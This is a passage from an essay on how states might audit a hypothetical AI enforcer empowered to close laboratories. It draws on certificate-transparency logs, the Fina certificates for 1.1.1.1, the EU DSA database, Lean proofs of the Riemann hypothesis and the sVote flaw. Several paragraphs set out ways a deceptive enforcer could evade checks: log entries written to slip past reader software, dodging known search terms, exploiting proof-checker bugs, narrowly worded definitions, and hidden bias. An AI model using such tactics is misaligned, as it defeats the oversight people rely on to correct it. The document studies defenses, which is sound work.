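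The logs are append-only, so an operator can add records but cannot change or remove old ones without leaving evidence. They rely on digital fingerprints, which reviewers can also use to compare two copies of a program. Changing a single letter in a file produces a completely different fingerprint. The log server fingerprints every certificate, joins the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprints each pair, and continues until only one is left, called the root. It then signs and publishes the root. If the operator later alters an old certificate, the root no longer matches, and anyone who kept a copy of the old root can prove the change.

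Checking a log takes very little work. The server shows that a certificate is in the log by supplying one neighbouring fingerprint for each level of pairing. A log of a million records has about 20 levels, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million, and a log of a billion has about 30. Programs called auditors use similar short proofs to confirm that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's, without having to interpret the certificates.

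A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of the log and show each to different people. *The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual defence, in which users compare the roots they have received. States could do the same with the enforcer's log by having an embassy clerk compare each day's root, a string of perhaps 64 characters, with the one that other embassies received.

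But an unaltered record can still be false. The log servers do not check whether a site's owner wanted a certificate, so they record a forged one like any other. They would also preserve a faulty sensor reading from the biology laboratory. The enforcer might also leave something out. Browsers discourage omissions by refusing certificates that lack proof of logging, and the states could similarly build door locks and DNA synthesisers that ignore any shutdown order without such proof. The enforcer would then find it hard to hide an order, but it could still omit an observation that should have stopped the order.

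### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a free service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that converts website names into the numerical addresses computers use. Millions of devices depend on it. Under the right conditions, an impostor with a valid certificate for 1.1.1.1 could read the requests devices send to the service and direct people to the wrong sites.

Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it had been testing its own system and had entered the wrong addresses. It also said it had destroyed the secret keys needed to use the certificates, but Cloudflare could not verify this. An attacker would have needed one of those keys, a victim whose device accepted Fina's certificates, and a way to intercept the victim's traffic. Microsoft's software accepted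 them by default, but Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple's products did not. Cloudflare found no evidence of an attack, although it acknowledged that it could not have seen some kinds of interception.

The certificates were in the public logs. Cloudflare operates such logs and runs a monitoring service that warns customers about unauthorised certificates, yet it missed these for more than eighteen months. It gave three reasons. Its system did not raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses. It had not built good enough filters for the alerts it could receive, and it managed so many names that its staff could not keep up by hand. Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all its own domains. Even a company that specialises in internet security was defeated by the same overload as people reading mortgage forms.

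Fina revoked five of the certificates within about half an hour, perhaps because someone spotted the mistake or because a test had ended. Another stayed valid for more than three months.

Outsiders eventually spotted the certificates, and somebody posted about them on Hacker News, a technology forum, on 1 September 2025. Over the next two days Cloudflare received two reports through its programme for disclosing security flaws, and its staff misjudged both. Zhang's *Incident Report* (2025), a message to a public mailing list run by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, then listed three certificates that were still valid. Cloudflare's team noticed the message on 3 September and declared an incident about an hour later. Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked the remaining ones the next morning.

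Cloudflare called the discovery lucky. Most programs that look up addresses do not require certificates to be in a public log, so an attacker could have used an unlogged certificate against them. Fina had logged its certificates anyway, as part of its standard procedure, according to iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*.

The log helped, because without it Zhang would have had nothing to find. But Cloudflare had the skill, the money, a strong motive and an exact search term, and it still did not search the log the right way. People reading the enforcer's logs would often have fewer of these advantages. An appeal body could also repeat Cloudflare's later mistake and misfile the one complaint that mattered.

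### How reliable are the monitors?

Most website owners cannot read the certificate logs themselves. Li and colleagues found that 88 public logs held 2.87 billion records by October 2018, and that following them required downloading about 30 gigabytes a day. Owners therefore use monitors, services that collect the records and let people search for their own sites. Li and colleagues searched five monitors for all the current certificates of the 1,000 most popular websites. The best monitor missed 12.6 per cent and the worst missed 52.3 per cent.

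Nobody had a complete list to compare these answers with, so Li and colleagues combined the results from all five monitors and treated the total as complete. The real gaps may therefore have been larger. The monitors did worst with the sites that had the most certificates. They did much better with less popular sites, and all five found the certificate of every site that had only one.

In early 2020 some of the same researchers followed six monitors for 52 days and tried to explain the gaps in their results. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, report that the monitors failed at some point to return between 8.4 and 65.7 per cent of the certificates. Some certificates were only late. For example, crt.sh eventually returned every certificate, nearly always within six days. Other failures came from ordinary programming decisions. Entrust's service never returned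 more than 5,000 results for a search, and Facebook's lost certificates between pages of results.

An attacker could have exploited some of these faults. Entrust's search treated capital and small letters as different, so a forged certificate for "WwW.fAceBoOK.cOm" would not have appeared when Facebook's staff searched for the name in small letters. Browsers ignore the difference and would have accepted the certificate. Sun and colleagues told the companies about the problems, and several may have fixed them since, but Cloudflare had a similar fault in 2025, when it failed to raise alerts for numerical addresses. An enforcer that wanted to hide something could study its readers' software and write the entry in a form the software would not display.

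Sun and colleagues propose adding "watchers", programs that send the same search to several monitors and investigate when the answers differ. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) considers a site owner whose hired monitor fails to report a forged certificate. It analyses a design whose receipts would let owners test a monitor at random or check several monitors against one another. The states could test the enforcer's readers in a similar way, by adding invented violations to each reader's copy of the log and counting how many the reader reports.

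### Billions of decisions by online platforms

A website's owner can easily judge a certificate, because the owner knows whether they asked for it. Decisions about people's conduct are harder to judge, and the largest public record of such decisions comes from social networks and online shops. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes or restricts something must give the user a statement of reasons. It must also send the statement to a public database, which opened in September 2023.

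The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* counted 3,804,771,378 statements from 367 platforms over 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Reading each for one minute would take some 44,000 people working eight-hour days. Forty-three per cent of the decisions were fully automated. Many of the statements are of little public interest. *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly · 2023*, a website that condenses the data into monthly totals, notes that Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings in a month. The daily files come to about four terabytes.

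Researchers analyse the database with software. *Trading nuance for scale?* retrieved 439 million statements about eight large social platforms from the database's first four months. It concluded that researchers and civil society groups could use the database despite its shortcomings.

Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, used the database to examine whether the same eight platforms had changed their moderation around the European Parliament elections of June 2024. The platforms' own risk reports described special measures, most extensively at Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. But the researchers found no meaningful change in 1.58 billion statements from March to October. They could not tell whether the platforms had done little or whether the structure of the database had hidden what they did.

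The platforms write the statements themselves, which makes the statements harder to use. Earlier research that Tessa and colleagues cite found that platforms met the formal requirements but left out many optional details, and that their entries often conflicted with their own transparency reports. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) concludes that the system's effectiveness depends on what platforms choose to report. The most common violation in the Commission's count is "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", from which a reader can learn almost nothing about which rule was broken.

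The database must also exclude personal data to protect users, as noted in *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which graded 25 real statements against ten questions about what a record of a decision should preserve. Every published statement gives the platform's name and whether the decision was automated, but does not reproduce the post. Readers can therefore count removals but cannot judge whether a particular removal was right. Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Big data, small answers* that the database falls short of all three of its legal aims: transparency, scrutiny of moderation decisions and monitoring the spread of illegal content.

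The enforcer's public log would have similar gaps, because it would have to leave out dangerous genetic sequences and probably the names of laboratory staff. Its drafters could at least avoid the other problems by requiring every entry to identify the rule, the sensor and the evidence, and by limiting the use of "other". Before adopting the format, they could test whether outsiders can pick out the wrongful shutdowns in a set of invented cases. If the outsiders couldn't, publishing more entries in the same format would not help.

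### Equal access to nuclear-test data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization collects data that could reveal a secret nuclear explosion. Its stations record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and traces of radioactive material. The treaty is not yet in force, but most of the network is working. Every member state can receive the raw data and the organisation's analysis. The treaty leaves member states to make the final judgement about whether an event was a nuclear test.

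That judgement takes several kinds of expertise. When North Korea tested a nuclear device in February 2013, seismic stations detected the tremor immediately. Fifty-five days later, a station in Japan picked up radioactive gases consistent with the test, and specialists had to work out whether the wind could have carried them from the site.

To do this work independently, a state needs a national data centre with suitable software, a reliable connection and trained staff. Large nuclear powers have institutes for this, while a small country may have one seismologist who also has to monitor earthquakes. The organisation offers training and equipment, and its NDC4All initiative aims to help every member establish a working centre. The need for such an initiative suggests that equal access to the data has not given members an equal ability to use it.

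The difference would matter most in a dispute. Once the treaty is in force, a state that suspects a test can request an on-site inspection, which needs 30 votes from the 51-member executive council. Some of those members would vote on evidence they could not analyse themselves. They could rely on the Vienna centre or on an ally, but would have to decide whom to believe if the two disagreed. Members of an enforcement treaty would face the same problem when voting on a disputed shutdown.

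The states would also lack the independent records that the test-ban system has. When a government secretly tests a bomb, seismic stations in many other countries record the tremor. But the enforcer would write the main record of its own conduct, so the states would need some sensors that it could not control.

### How many records would somebody have to read?

Suppose the enforcer breaks its mandate once in every million records, and the states decide to check the log by reading entries at random. If *p* is the share of records that contain a violation, the chance of reading *n* records without meeting one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, this has to fall to 0.05, which gives

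*n* ≈ ln(20) / *p* ≈ 3 / *p*

With *p* at one in a million, the readers need about three million records.

| Violations | Records to read | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5,000 hours, or 2.5 working years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 50,000 hours, or 25 working years |

A working year is again 2,000 hours, so a hundred readers could finish even the largest of these samples in three months.

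A minute is not long for an entry that may include a genetic sequence, and the calculation assumes that readers recognise every violation they see. If they recognise only half, they need to read six million records. If they find no violations, the states would have good reason to believe that violations were rarer than one in a million, but a log of ten billion records could still contain thousands of them. Random reading is especially poor at finding a single violation. If a log of one million records contains exactly one, readers have to read 950,000 records for a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

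Targeted search does better when readers know something the violations are likely to have in common. Suppose a search for shutdowns based on one unreliable type of sensor returns 1 per cent of the log, including 80 per cent of the violations. Violations are then 80 times as common in the search results as in the whole log, so readers need to check about 37,500 records instead of three million. One person could do that in under four months.

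The Fina case shows how large the advantage can be. If a log of eight billion records contained each of the twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 once, someone reading at random would need to read about 1.8 billion records for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, whereas a search for "1.1.1.1" takes seconds. Once Zhang had named Fina, other people on the mailing list searched for more of its certificates. By the next day they had found one for 2.2.2.2, which belongs to the software company Oracle, and others for private network addresses and for names with spaces in them. Fina had only about two hundred current certificates, so someone could even have read the whole list in an afternoon.

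But nobody ran those searches until somebody had a reason to suspect Fina. A targeted search finds only what its designer thought to look for, and readers usually don't know what share of the violations it misses. If the enforcer could learn the search terms, it could avoid them. The states would do best to spend most of their readers' time on targeted searches and the rest on random samples, which the enforcer couldn't anticipate as long as it didn't choose the entries. Readers could then base new searches on any violations they found in the samples. AI reviewers might read every entry and make sampling unnecessary, but people would then need a way to check the reviewers.

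### Records that explain less

An investigator who finds the right log entry may still not understand it. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and investigators read this text to learn why a model acted as it did. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that the leading models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning. The institute does not think other methods can fully replace reading a model's reasoning yet.

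If the trend continues, the director might find the sensor readings in the log, followed by an order to close the laboratory, with no reasoning in between. The appeal body could ask the enforcer for an explanation, but one written afterwards might be plausible without being the real reason.

The states could rely less on the enforcer's reasoning if they required each log entry to contain enough evidence to justify the action. The entry for a shutdown might need to include a sequence reading, a confirming measurement from another supplier's sensor, and a record of the laboratory's purchases. The appeal body could then decide whether the evidence supported the shutdown, regardless of how the enforcer had reached its decision.

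This would protect a laboratory that had done nothing wrong. But it would not reveal an enforcer that secretly favoured one country by closing only other countries' illegal laboratories, because the evidence in every entry would be sound. Readers could discover the bias only by comparing the laboratories it closed with those it left alone, so the log would also have to record the cases in which the enforcer looked at a laboratory and did nothing. These would far outnumber the closures, so readers would have much more to read.

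## Who could check the enforcer's proofs?

Unlike a log, a machine-checked proof can grow to millions of lines without giving people more to read, because a small program checks every step. People need to examine only what the proof establishes and whether they can rely on the program. In November 2026 mathematicians confirmed a 17-million-line proof in a day, although nobody had read it in full. The enforcer's proofs could be as easy to run through a checker, but deciding whether they prove the right things would be much harder.

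### What is left for people to read

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A formal proof includes every step, even those an ordinary proof leaves for a trained reader to fill in, so it is too long to check by hand and mathematicians use software instead. The most popular program among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Its users maintain Mathlib, a shared library with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

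Much of Lean helps people and AI systems write proofs, and nobody has to trust that part, because every proof has to pass the kernel, a small component that checks each step (Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*). If an AI writes nonsense, the kernel should reject it. The programmer Adam Langley concludes that, in theory, once the statement is right, it matters only that a proof exists, not what it contains (Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*).

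The reader still has to examine the statement, the definitions it uses, the axioms and the checker. If the enforcer's builders publish a proof that no shutdown order goes out without approval, a reader would need to look up the definitions of "shutdown order" and "approval". The builders could also have hidden the conclusion among the axioms, which are assumed without proof. This is easy to catch because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on.

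### Seventeen million lines in a day

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed. For every complex number *s*, it holds that

*if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½*

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, the company's AI. It consisted of 175,187 files of Lean code, with no readable paper. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the files, two files contain the whole claim and the rest support it.

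Volunteers certified the proof the next day in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They followed four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) eight days before the proof appeared.

- Is the statement right? Alpöge had used Mathlib's own version of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
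- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
- Does it prove that statement? Volunteers wrote a separate file containing the hypothesis and nothing from Alpöge's code, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorems matched.
- Is the proof valid? Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it. They ran on a plain data file, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere.

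The first answer was easy because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the formal statement more than a year earlier, so nobody could have worded it to suit this proof. Vetting the statement still took some knowledge. For example, it includes the condition *s* ≠ 1 because the zeta function has no value at 1, whereas Lean gives every function some value everywhere. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

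None of this required anyone to understand the argument. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide for human readers, but it is a working draft that leaves thirteen steps unproved and refers to the Lean code for support. The lack of a complete explanation frustrates mathematicians, who want to know why the hypothesis is true, but states checking an enforcer could accept it because they mainly need to know that the proved statement holds.

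The computing power is within reach too. Sutherland's fastest check of the full proof took under four minutes on a large server and needed about 50 gigabytes of memory. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a shorter version of about 76,000 lines. It proves exactly the same theorems, so the experts did not have to vet the statement again. Rubinstein ran six checkers on it in five hours, and all accepted it. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a Chinese technology report, that the short version takes one to two hours to build on a machine with 12 processor cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, which is a good home computer.

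### When the checker is wrong

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separate checker, both accepted the disproof, but it was wrong. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the failure to two unrelated bugs. The kernel failed to inspect one faulty expression, and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, so an up-to-date copy would have caught the error.

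Lawrence Paulson, who works on a rival proof assistant, wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialised in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, had caught all of them. A second checker is worth running as long as people keep it up to date.

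What appears on the screen can also mislead people. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits found a bug outside the kernel that made Lean display ticks beside an absurdly short "proof" of the theorem.

Lean's developers responded with checkers that come with proofs of their own. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche. Claude wrote it under Joachim Breitner's supervision, along with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent. A bug in the compiler used to build con-leche could still cause a wrong answer, so the developers made a second version in another programming language, which uses a different compiler. Both versions checked the Riemann proof.

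Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. But an enforcer with something to hide would have a strong reason to look for one. The states could make such a bug harder to exploit by each choosing a checker after the builders had submitted the proof. They could also keep the proof file and check it again whenever someone wrote a better checker.

### Five of seven signatures

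Mathematicians had agreed for over a century on what the Riemann hypothesis means. Nobody has an agreed definition of a wrongful shutdown, so the enforcer's builders would probably begin with something simpler. Suppose seven officials from different countries each hold a digital signing key, and the builders promise that the enforcer will issue no shutdown order without five of the seven signatures. They might write this as

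*∀ t, ∀ o: Issued(o, t) ∧ Shutdown(o) → |{k ∈ K : Signed(k, o, t)}| ≥ 5*

Here *K* is the set of seven keys. *Issued(o, t)* means that the enforcer sends order *o* at time *t*, and *Signed(k, o, t)* means that by time *t* it has received a valid signature on that order from key *k*. The vertical bars count the keys. In words, the enforcer sends a shutdown order only if it has already received valid signatures on that order from at least five keys.

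Small changes would matter a great deal. If the formula counted signatures instead of keys, one official could sign five times. If *Signed* did not include the time, the enforcer could collect the signatures a week after closing the laboratory. A trained reader would spot either mistake in a single line, but might miss it in several thousand lines of definitions.

A valid proof of this statement would cover every possible sequence of messages, but it would still leave a lot open.

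| Part of the statement | What a valid proof leaves open | Who might be able to tell |
|---|---|---|
| The seven keys | Does one government control several of them? Can the enforcer replace them? | Governments, and whoever registers the keys |
| Signed | Did somebody threaten or deceive the official, or steal the key? | The officials, police, journalists |
| Shutdown | Does the definition cover every act that would close a laboratory? | Biologists, engineers, laboratory staff |
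| Issued | Can the enforcer act through a channel that the model leaves out? | Engineers who know the equipment |
| At least five | Did the signers have good evidence, and are five enough? | Appeal judges, politicians, citizens |

The proof also applies only to the program in the published file, which may not be the one the machine is running.

The definition of a shutdown would probably cause the most trouble. If it covered only orders that lock doors or disable equipment, the enforcer could still cut the laboratory's electricity, freeze its bank account or tell its suppliers to stop deliveries without an official's signature. The builders could broaden the definition to any order that slows a laboratory's work, but that would include routine requests, such as pausing for an inspection, and the officials might end up signing hundreds of orders a day without reading them. A logician cannot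 decide how broad the definition should be, because that depends on how much interference the states are willing to allow.

The builders could even define *Shutdown* so narrowly that no order qualifies. The theorem would then be true, and every checker would accept the proof, no matter how many laboratories the enforcer closed. The states could guard against this by also demanding proofs that specific orders count as shutdowns, starting with the one that closed the director's laboratory.

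#### Why mathematics gives more warning

Mathematicians make mistakes in formal statements too, but they often discover them. Buzzard's post on the Xena blog gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles but is false. It requires that *aⁿ + bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone who tried to prove this version would fail and look for the reason. But a signature rule that is too weak would be easier to prove than the intended one, so the builders might never notice the mistake.

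Long definitions make the problem worse. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the most irregular members of the list. The best evidence that these definitions were right was that Axiom's system had proved the theorem. This is reasonable evidence, because mathematicians already believed the theorem and a garbled version would probably be false. The states would have no such independent reason to expect a proof to fail if a rule were badly worded.

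Readers may also assume that a proof covers more than it does. By the time of Buzzard's post, OpenAI had released 290 mathematical results with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but someone who heard only that a result came with a Lean proof could easily assume that the proof covered the main theorem. A government could create the same false impression by announcing that its enforcer was "proved safe" when the proof covered only the signatures.

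Amazon already uses proofs for software that resembles the signature rule. Its Cedar language lets companies write policies on who may do what in a computer system. According to Lean's website, Amazon's engineers prove security properties of a model of Cedar written in Lean. They then run the model and the real software on the same inputs and compare the answers. Because the proof covers only the model, confidence in the real software also depends on this testing.

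### Does a proof need readers?

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that proofs would never give people the confidence in software that they give in mathematics. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another, use it in their own work and find its mistakes. Proofs about programs are so long and boring that hardly anyone would give them this scrutiny. Computer output saying that a program had been verified would therefore give people little reason to trust it. De Millo and colleagues also expected the specifications of real software to be long and complicated, and to keep changing.

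The best-known reply is seL4, the core of an operating system, which controls what other programs can reach. In 2009 its developers completed a machine-checked proof that its code does what its specification requires. According to the project's own retrospective, which Langley cites, the team spent about ten times as long on the proof as on designing and writing the software. The proof was more than twenty times as long as the code, and very few people have probably read it all. Yet seL4 has performed well under attack. In an American military project, professional hackers with access to one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer could not break into its critical systems, which seL4 helped to isolate.

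The original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler and some low-level code worked correctly. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler. The assumptions were stated openly, so outsiders could decide which ones worried them.

AI has also weakened the objection that software changes too fast for proofs to keep up. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. So the enforcer's builders could plausibly produce a new proof for every update, but they would have to show separately that the update had not changed the meaning of any definition.

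De Millo and colleagues seem to have been wrong that people must read a proof before they can rely on it, but right that confidence comes from other people's scrutiny. In the Riemann certification, experts had vetted Mathlib's definitions, strangers had written competing checkers, and dozens of volunteers repeated the compilation. They could concentrate on a short statement and a few programs because the checkers dealt with the other 17 million lines. The objection about specifications holds up much better, since the enforcer's specifications would have to describe laboratories, officials and harm.

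### The Swiss votes that could have changed

Before 2019, Swiss Post was preparing to offer internet voting to every voter in the cantons that wanted it, using sVote, a system made by Scytl. Each voter's computer encrypted the ballot. Servers later had to decrypt the ballots without revealing who had cast which, so several servers in turn shuffled and re-encrypted them.

A dishonest server could replace some of the ballots while shuffling them. A shuffle proof is meant to prevent that. The server publishes mathematical evidence that the ballots it passed on contain exactly the votes it received, without revealing their order, and auditors check the evidence with software. This proof covers only one count, whereas the seL4 proof covers everything the program might do. The enforcer could publish both kinds.

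Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019), in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*, found that sVote's shuffle proofs could not be relied on. The proofs used commitments, the digital sealed envelopes that Kroll and colleagues recommend for keeping rules fixed. A commitment's contents are fixed only if nobody knows a certain secret about the numbers used to set up the system. In sVote, the servers chose those numbers in a way that could give their operator the secret, and the auditors' software did not check how the numbers were chosen. An operator who kept the secret could alter votes and still produce a proof that passed verification. Lewis and her colleagues published examples of these false proofs so that others could confirm the problem.

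Scytl also had a formal proof that sVote was secure. Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to think the proof contained an error, but its conclusion failed because it depended on the shuffle proofs being sound, and they were not.

As far as Haines, Lewis and colleagues could tell in *How not to prove your election outcome*, official audits had missed the flaw too. sVote contained a safe way to choose the numbers but did not use it, and the code was so convoluted that apparently no auditor noticed. The specification described the unsafe method, so an auditor who compared the code with the specification would have found that they agreed.

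Once the code was out, three teams found the flaw independently: Lewis, Pereira and Teague; Thomas Haines in Norway; and Rolf Haenni in Switzerland. Swiss law required the code to be available free of charge on the internet and allowed anyone to study it and publish the results. But Swiss Post had attached conditions to its official test, including a 45-day delay before researchers could publish a vulnerability. Lewis and her colleagues refused to sign them and used a copy of the code already circulating online.

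Swiss Post and Scytl confirmed the analysis, and Switzerland suspended the programme after the researchers reported a third critical flaw, according to Lewis and colleagues. An earlier version, which four cantons had been using since 2016, contained one of the weaknesses the researchers found. Another weakness turned up in Scytl's system in New South Wales, Australia, during an election. The code there had not been open to public review, and Haines and colleagues think the problem would probably have gone unnoticed without the Swiss disclosure.

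This is strong evidence for publishing the enforcer's proofs together with everything they assume, but weaker evidence that publication is enough, because the people who found the flaw were specialists in this kind of cryptography and had looked at only a small part of the code. They saw no sign that anyone had planted the flaw, but pointed out that a saboteur would choose one that looked like an accident. For the enforcer's proofs, the states should generate any such numbers together, in public, by a method each of them can repeat.

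### Running the checker and judging the rule

Almost anyone with a decent computer could run a checker on the enforcer's proofs. A small country could do this as well as a large one, though it couldn't analyze nuclear-test data as well. If the builders falsely claimed to have a proof, somebody would expose them within days.

Far fewer people could judge whether the proved rule is the right one. They would need to be able to read the formal language, know how a laboratory works and understand what the states meant by the treaty. Hardly anyone can do all three, so the states would need mixed teams. The Riemann case suggests having those teams write and publish the formal rules before the builders start on the proofs. Builders who wrote their own rules would be tempted to choose ones they could easily prove.

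People who cannot read a formula could still help test it. The laboratory's director might not understand the symbols in the signature rule, but could probably name a dozen ways to put a laboratory out of business. Engineers could then check whether the definition of a shutdown covers each one.

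## How can outsiders tell which experts to rely on?

The engineers and biologists who test the enforcer's rules would report to people who cannot repeat their work. Delegates voting on the enforcer's mandate and citizens reading about the closed laboratory would mostly have to decide whom to believe. Philosophers have asked when it is reasonable to rely on others in this way, and economists have tested ways to make auditors more honest.

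### Believing what somebody else has checked

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that people can rationally believe things they have no evidence for. Suppose an engineer studies the enforcer's log and concludes that nobody tampered with it. A delegate who could not follow the analysis may still have good reason to think the engineer did it properly. Hardwig thinks this is enough for the delegate to rationally believe that nobody tampered with the log. Otherwise, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and they would become more irrational as the society learned more.

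But the delegate's reasons are about the engineer and add no evidence about the log. If the delegate tells a journalist, who tells the public, the chain is sound only if it traces back to somebody who has seen the evidence.

Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting data. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in it. In a review of the laboratory case, the virologist would likewise rely on the engineer for the log, and the engineer would rely on the virologist for the genetic sequence.

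Hardwig is less helpful about how to choose an expert. Laypeople can expose only the more obvious frauds by asking questions. They can ask other experts, but then they depend on those experts too. They may also reasonably reject an expert who is biased, lying or protecting colleagues. When the best experts disagree, Hardwig advises laypeople to suspend judgement or accept that their choice has no rational basis. A delegate cannot easily follow that advice, because the laboratory stays closed while the delegate is undecided.

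### Two virologists and five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001), also a philosopher, asked in *Experts* whether a layperson could do better than this without becoming an expert. Suppose a virologist hired by the laboratory's director says the staff were making a vaccine, which would mean the enforcer exceeded its mandate. A virologist advising the treaty panel says they were assembling a forbidden virus, which would mean the enforcer stayed within its mandate. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help a delegate choose between the two virologists.

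The delegate could start with the two experts' arguments. Only a virologist can assess most of the important claims, but Goldman thinks an outsider can still learn from how the experts answer each other. If the director's virologist answers every point and the panel's virologist never manages to, the director's virologist probably knows more. Speed and polish are much weaker signs, since a well-coached witness can have both. Secrecy could make even unanswered points misleading here. If only the panel's virologist may see the genetic sequence, the director's virologist will leave points unanswered for lack of access, not lack of expertise.

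The delegate could also count how many other experts agree with each side. Goldman uses probability theory to show when this helps. Let *H* be the claim that the enforcer exceeded its mandate, and let *X* and *Y* stand for two experts each believing *H*. Learning that both believe it multiplies the odds in favour of *H* by

*[P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) ÷ P(Y | X and not H)]*

The first bracket is the weight of one expert's opinion, and the second is what a second expert's opinion adds. If the second expert is equally likely to agree with the first whether the first is right or wrong, the second bracket equals 1 and the second opinion adds nothing.

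Suppose the delegate initially thinks *H* is 50 per cent likely. The first expert would support *H* 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false, so their support raises the probability to 80 per cent. How much a second expert's support adds depends on how that expert reached the same view.

| How the second expert works | Chance of agreeing if the first is right | Chance of agreeing if the first is wrong | Probability of *H* after hearing both |
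|---|---|---|---|
| Investigates separately | 80% | 20% | 94% |
| Reads the first expert's report critically | 90% | 60% | 86% |
| Repeats whatever the first expert says | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real problem with an enforcer that keeps the only record. Agreement among experts can be good evidence of what a log entry means, but it is no evidence that the entry is true. A hundred virologists could read the same entry independently and agree that it shows a forbidden virus, and they would all be wrong if the sensor was faulty.

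Goldman's third kind of evidence is the opinion of people who assess experts, including the institutions that award degrees. Knowing whether each expert on the sequence has a doctorate in virology would help the delegate judge them. No institution has experience certifying people to judge whether an enforcement AI has kept to its mandate, and the first people to qualify might learn the job from the system's builders. The Swiss audits that missed the flaw in the voting proofs suggest that official standing is also an imperfect guide.

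Experts' interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Some of the gap could arise because companies fund studies of their most promising drugs, but it is large enough to justify caution. In the laboratory case, the director pays one virologist, and the other works for states that chose to create the enforcer, so both have a reason to favour one side. Worse, a whole profession can share a bias. If every specialist in checking enforcers earns a living from the enforcer's existence, few will want to conclude that it should not exist.

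Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Laypeople can therefore identify good astronomers by waiting to see whose predictions come true. Similarly, if inspectors opened the laboratory's freezers and sequenced the contents on their own equipment, the delegate would learn which virologist had been right. After fifty such cases, the panel would have a useful record of whose opinions to trust.

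Some questions would never get such a clear answer. The enforcer might have destroyed the samples, or the dispute might be about what the staff meant to do with them. Whether a shutdown exceeded the mandate also depends partly on what the treaty means, and a later court ruling on that would show only which expert the judges agreed with. So the panel should ask its experts to state their factual predictions separately from their views on the treaty, so somebody can score the predictions.

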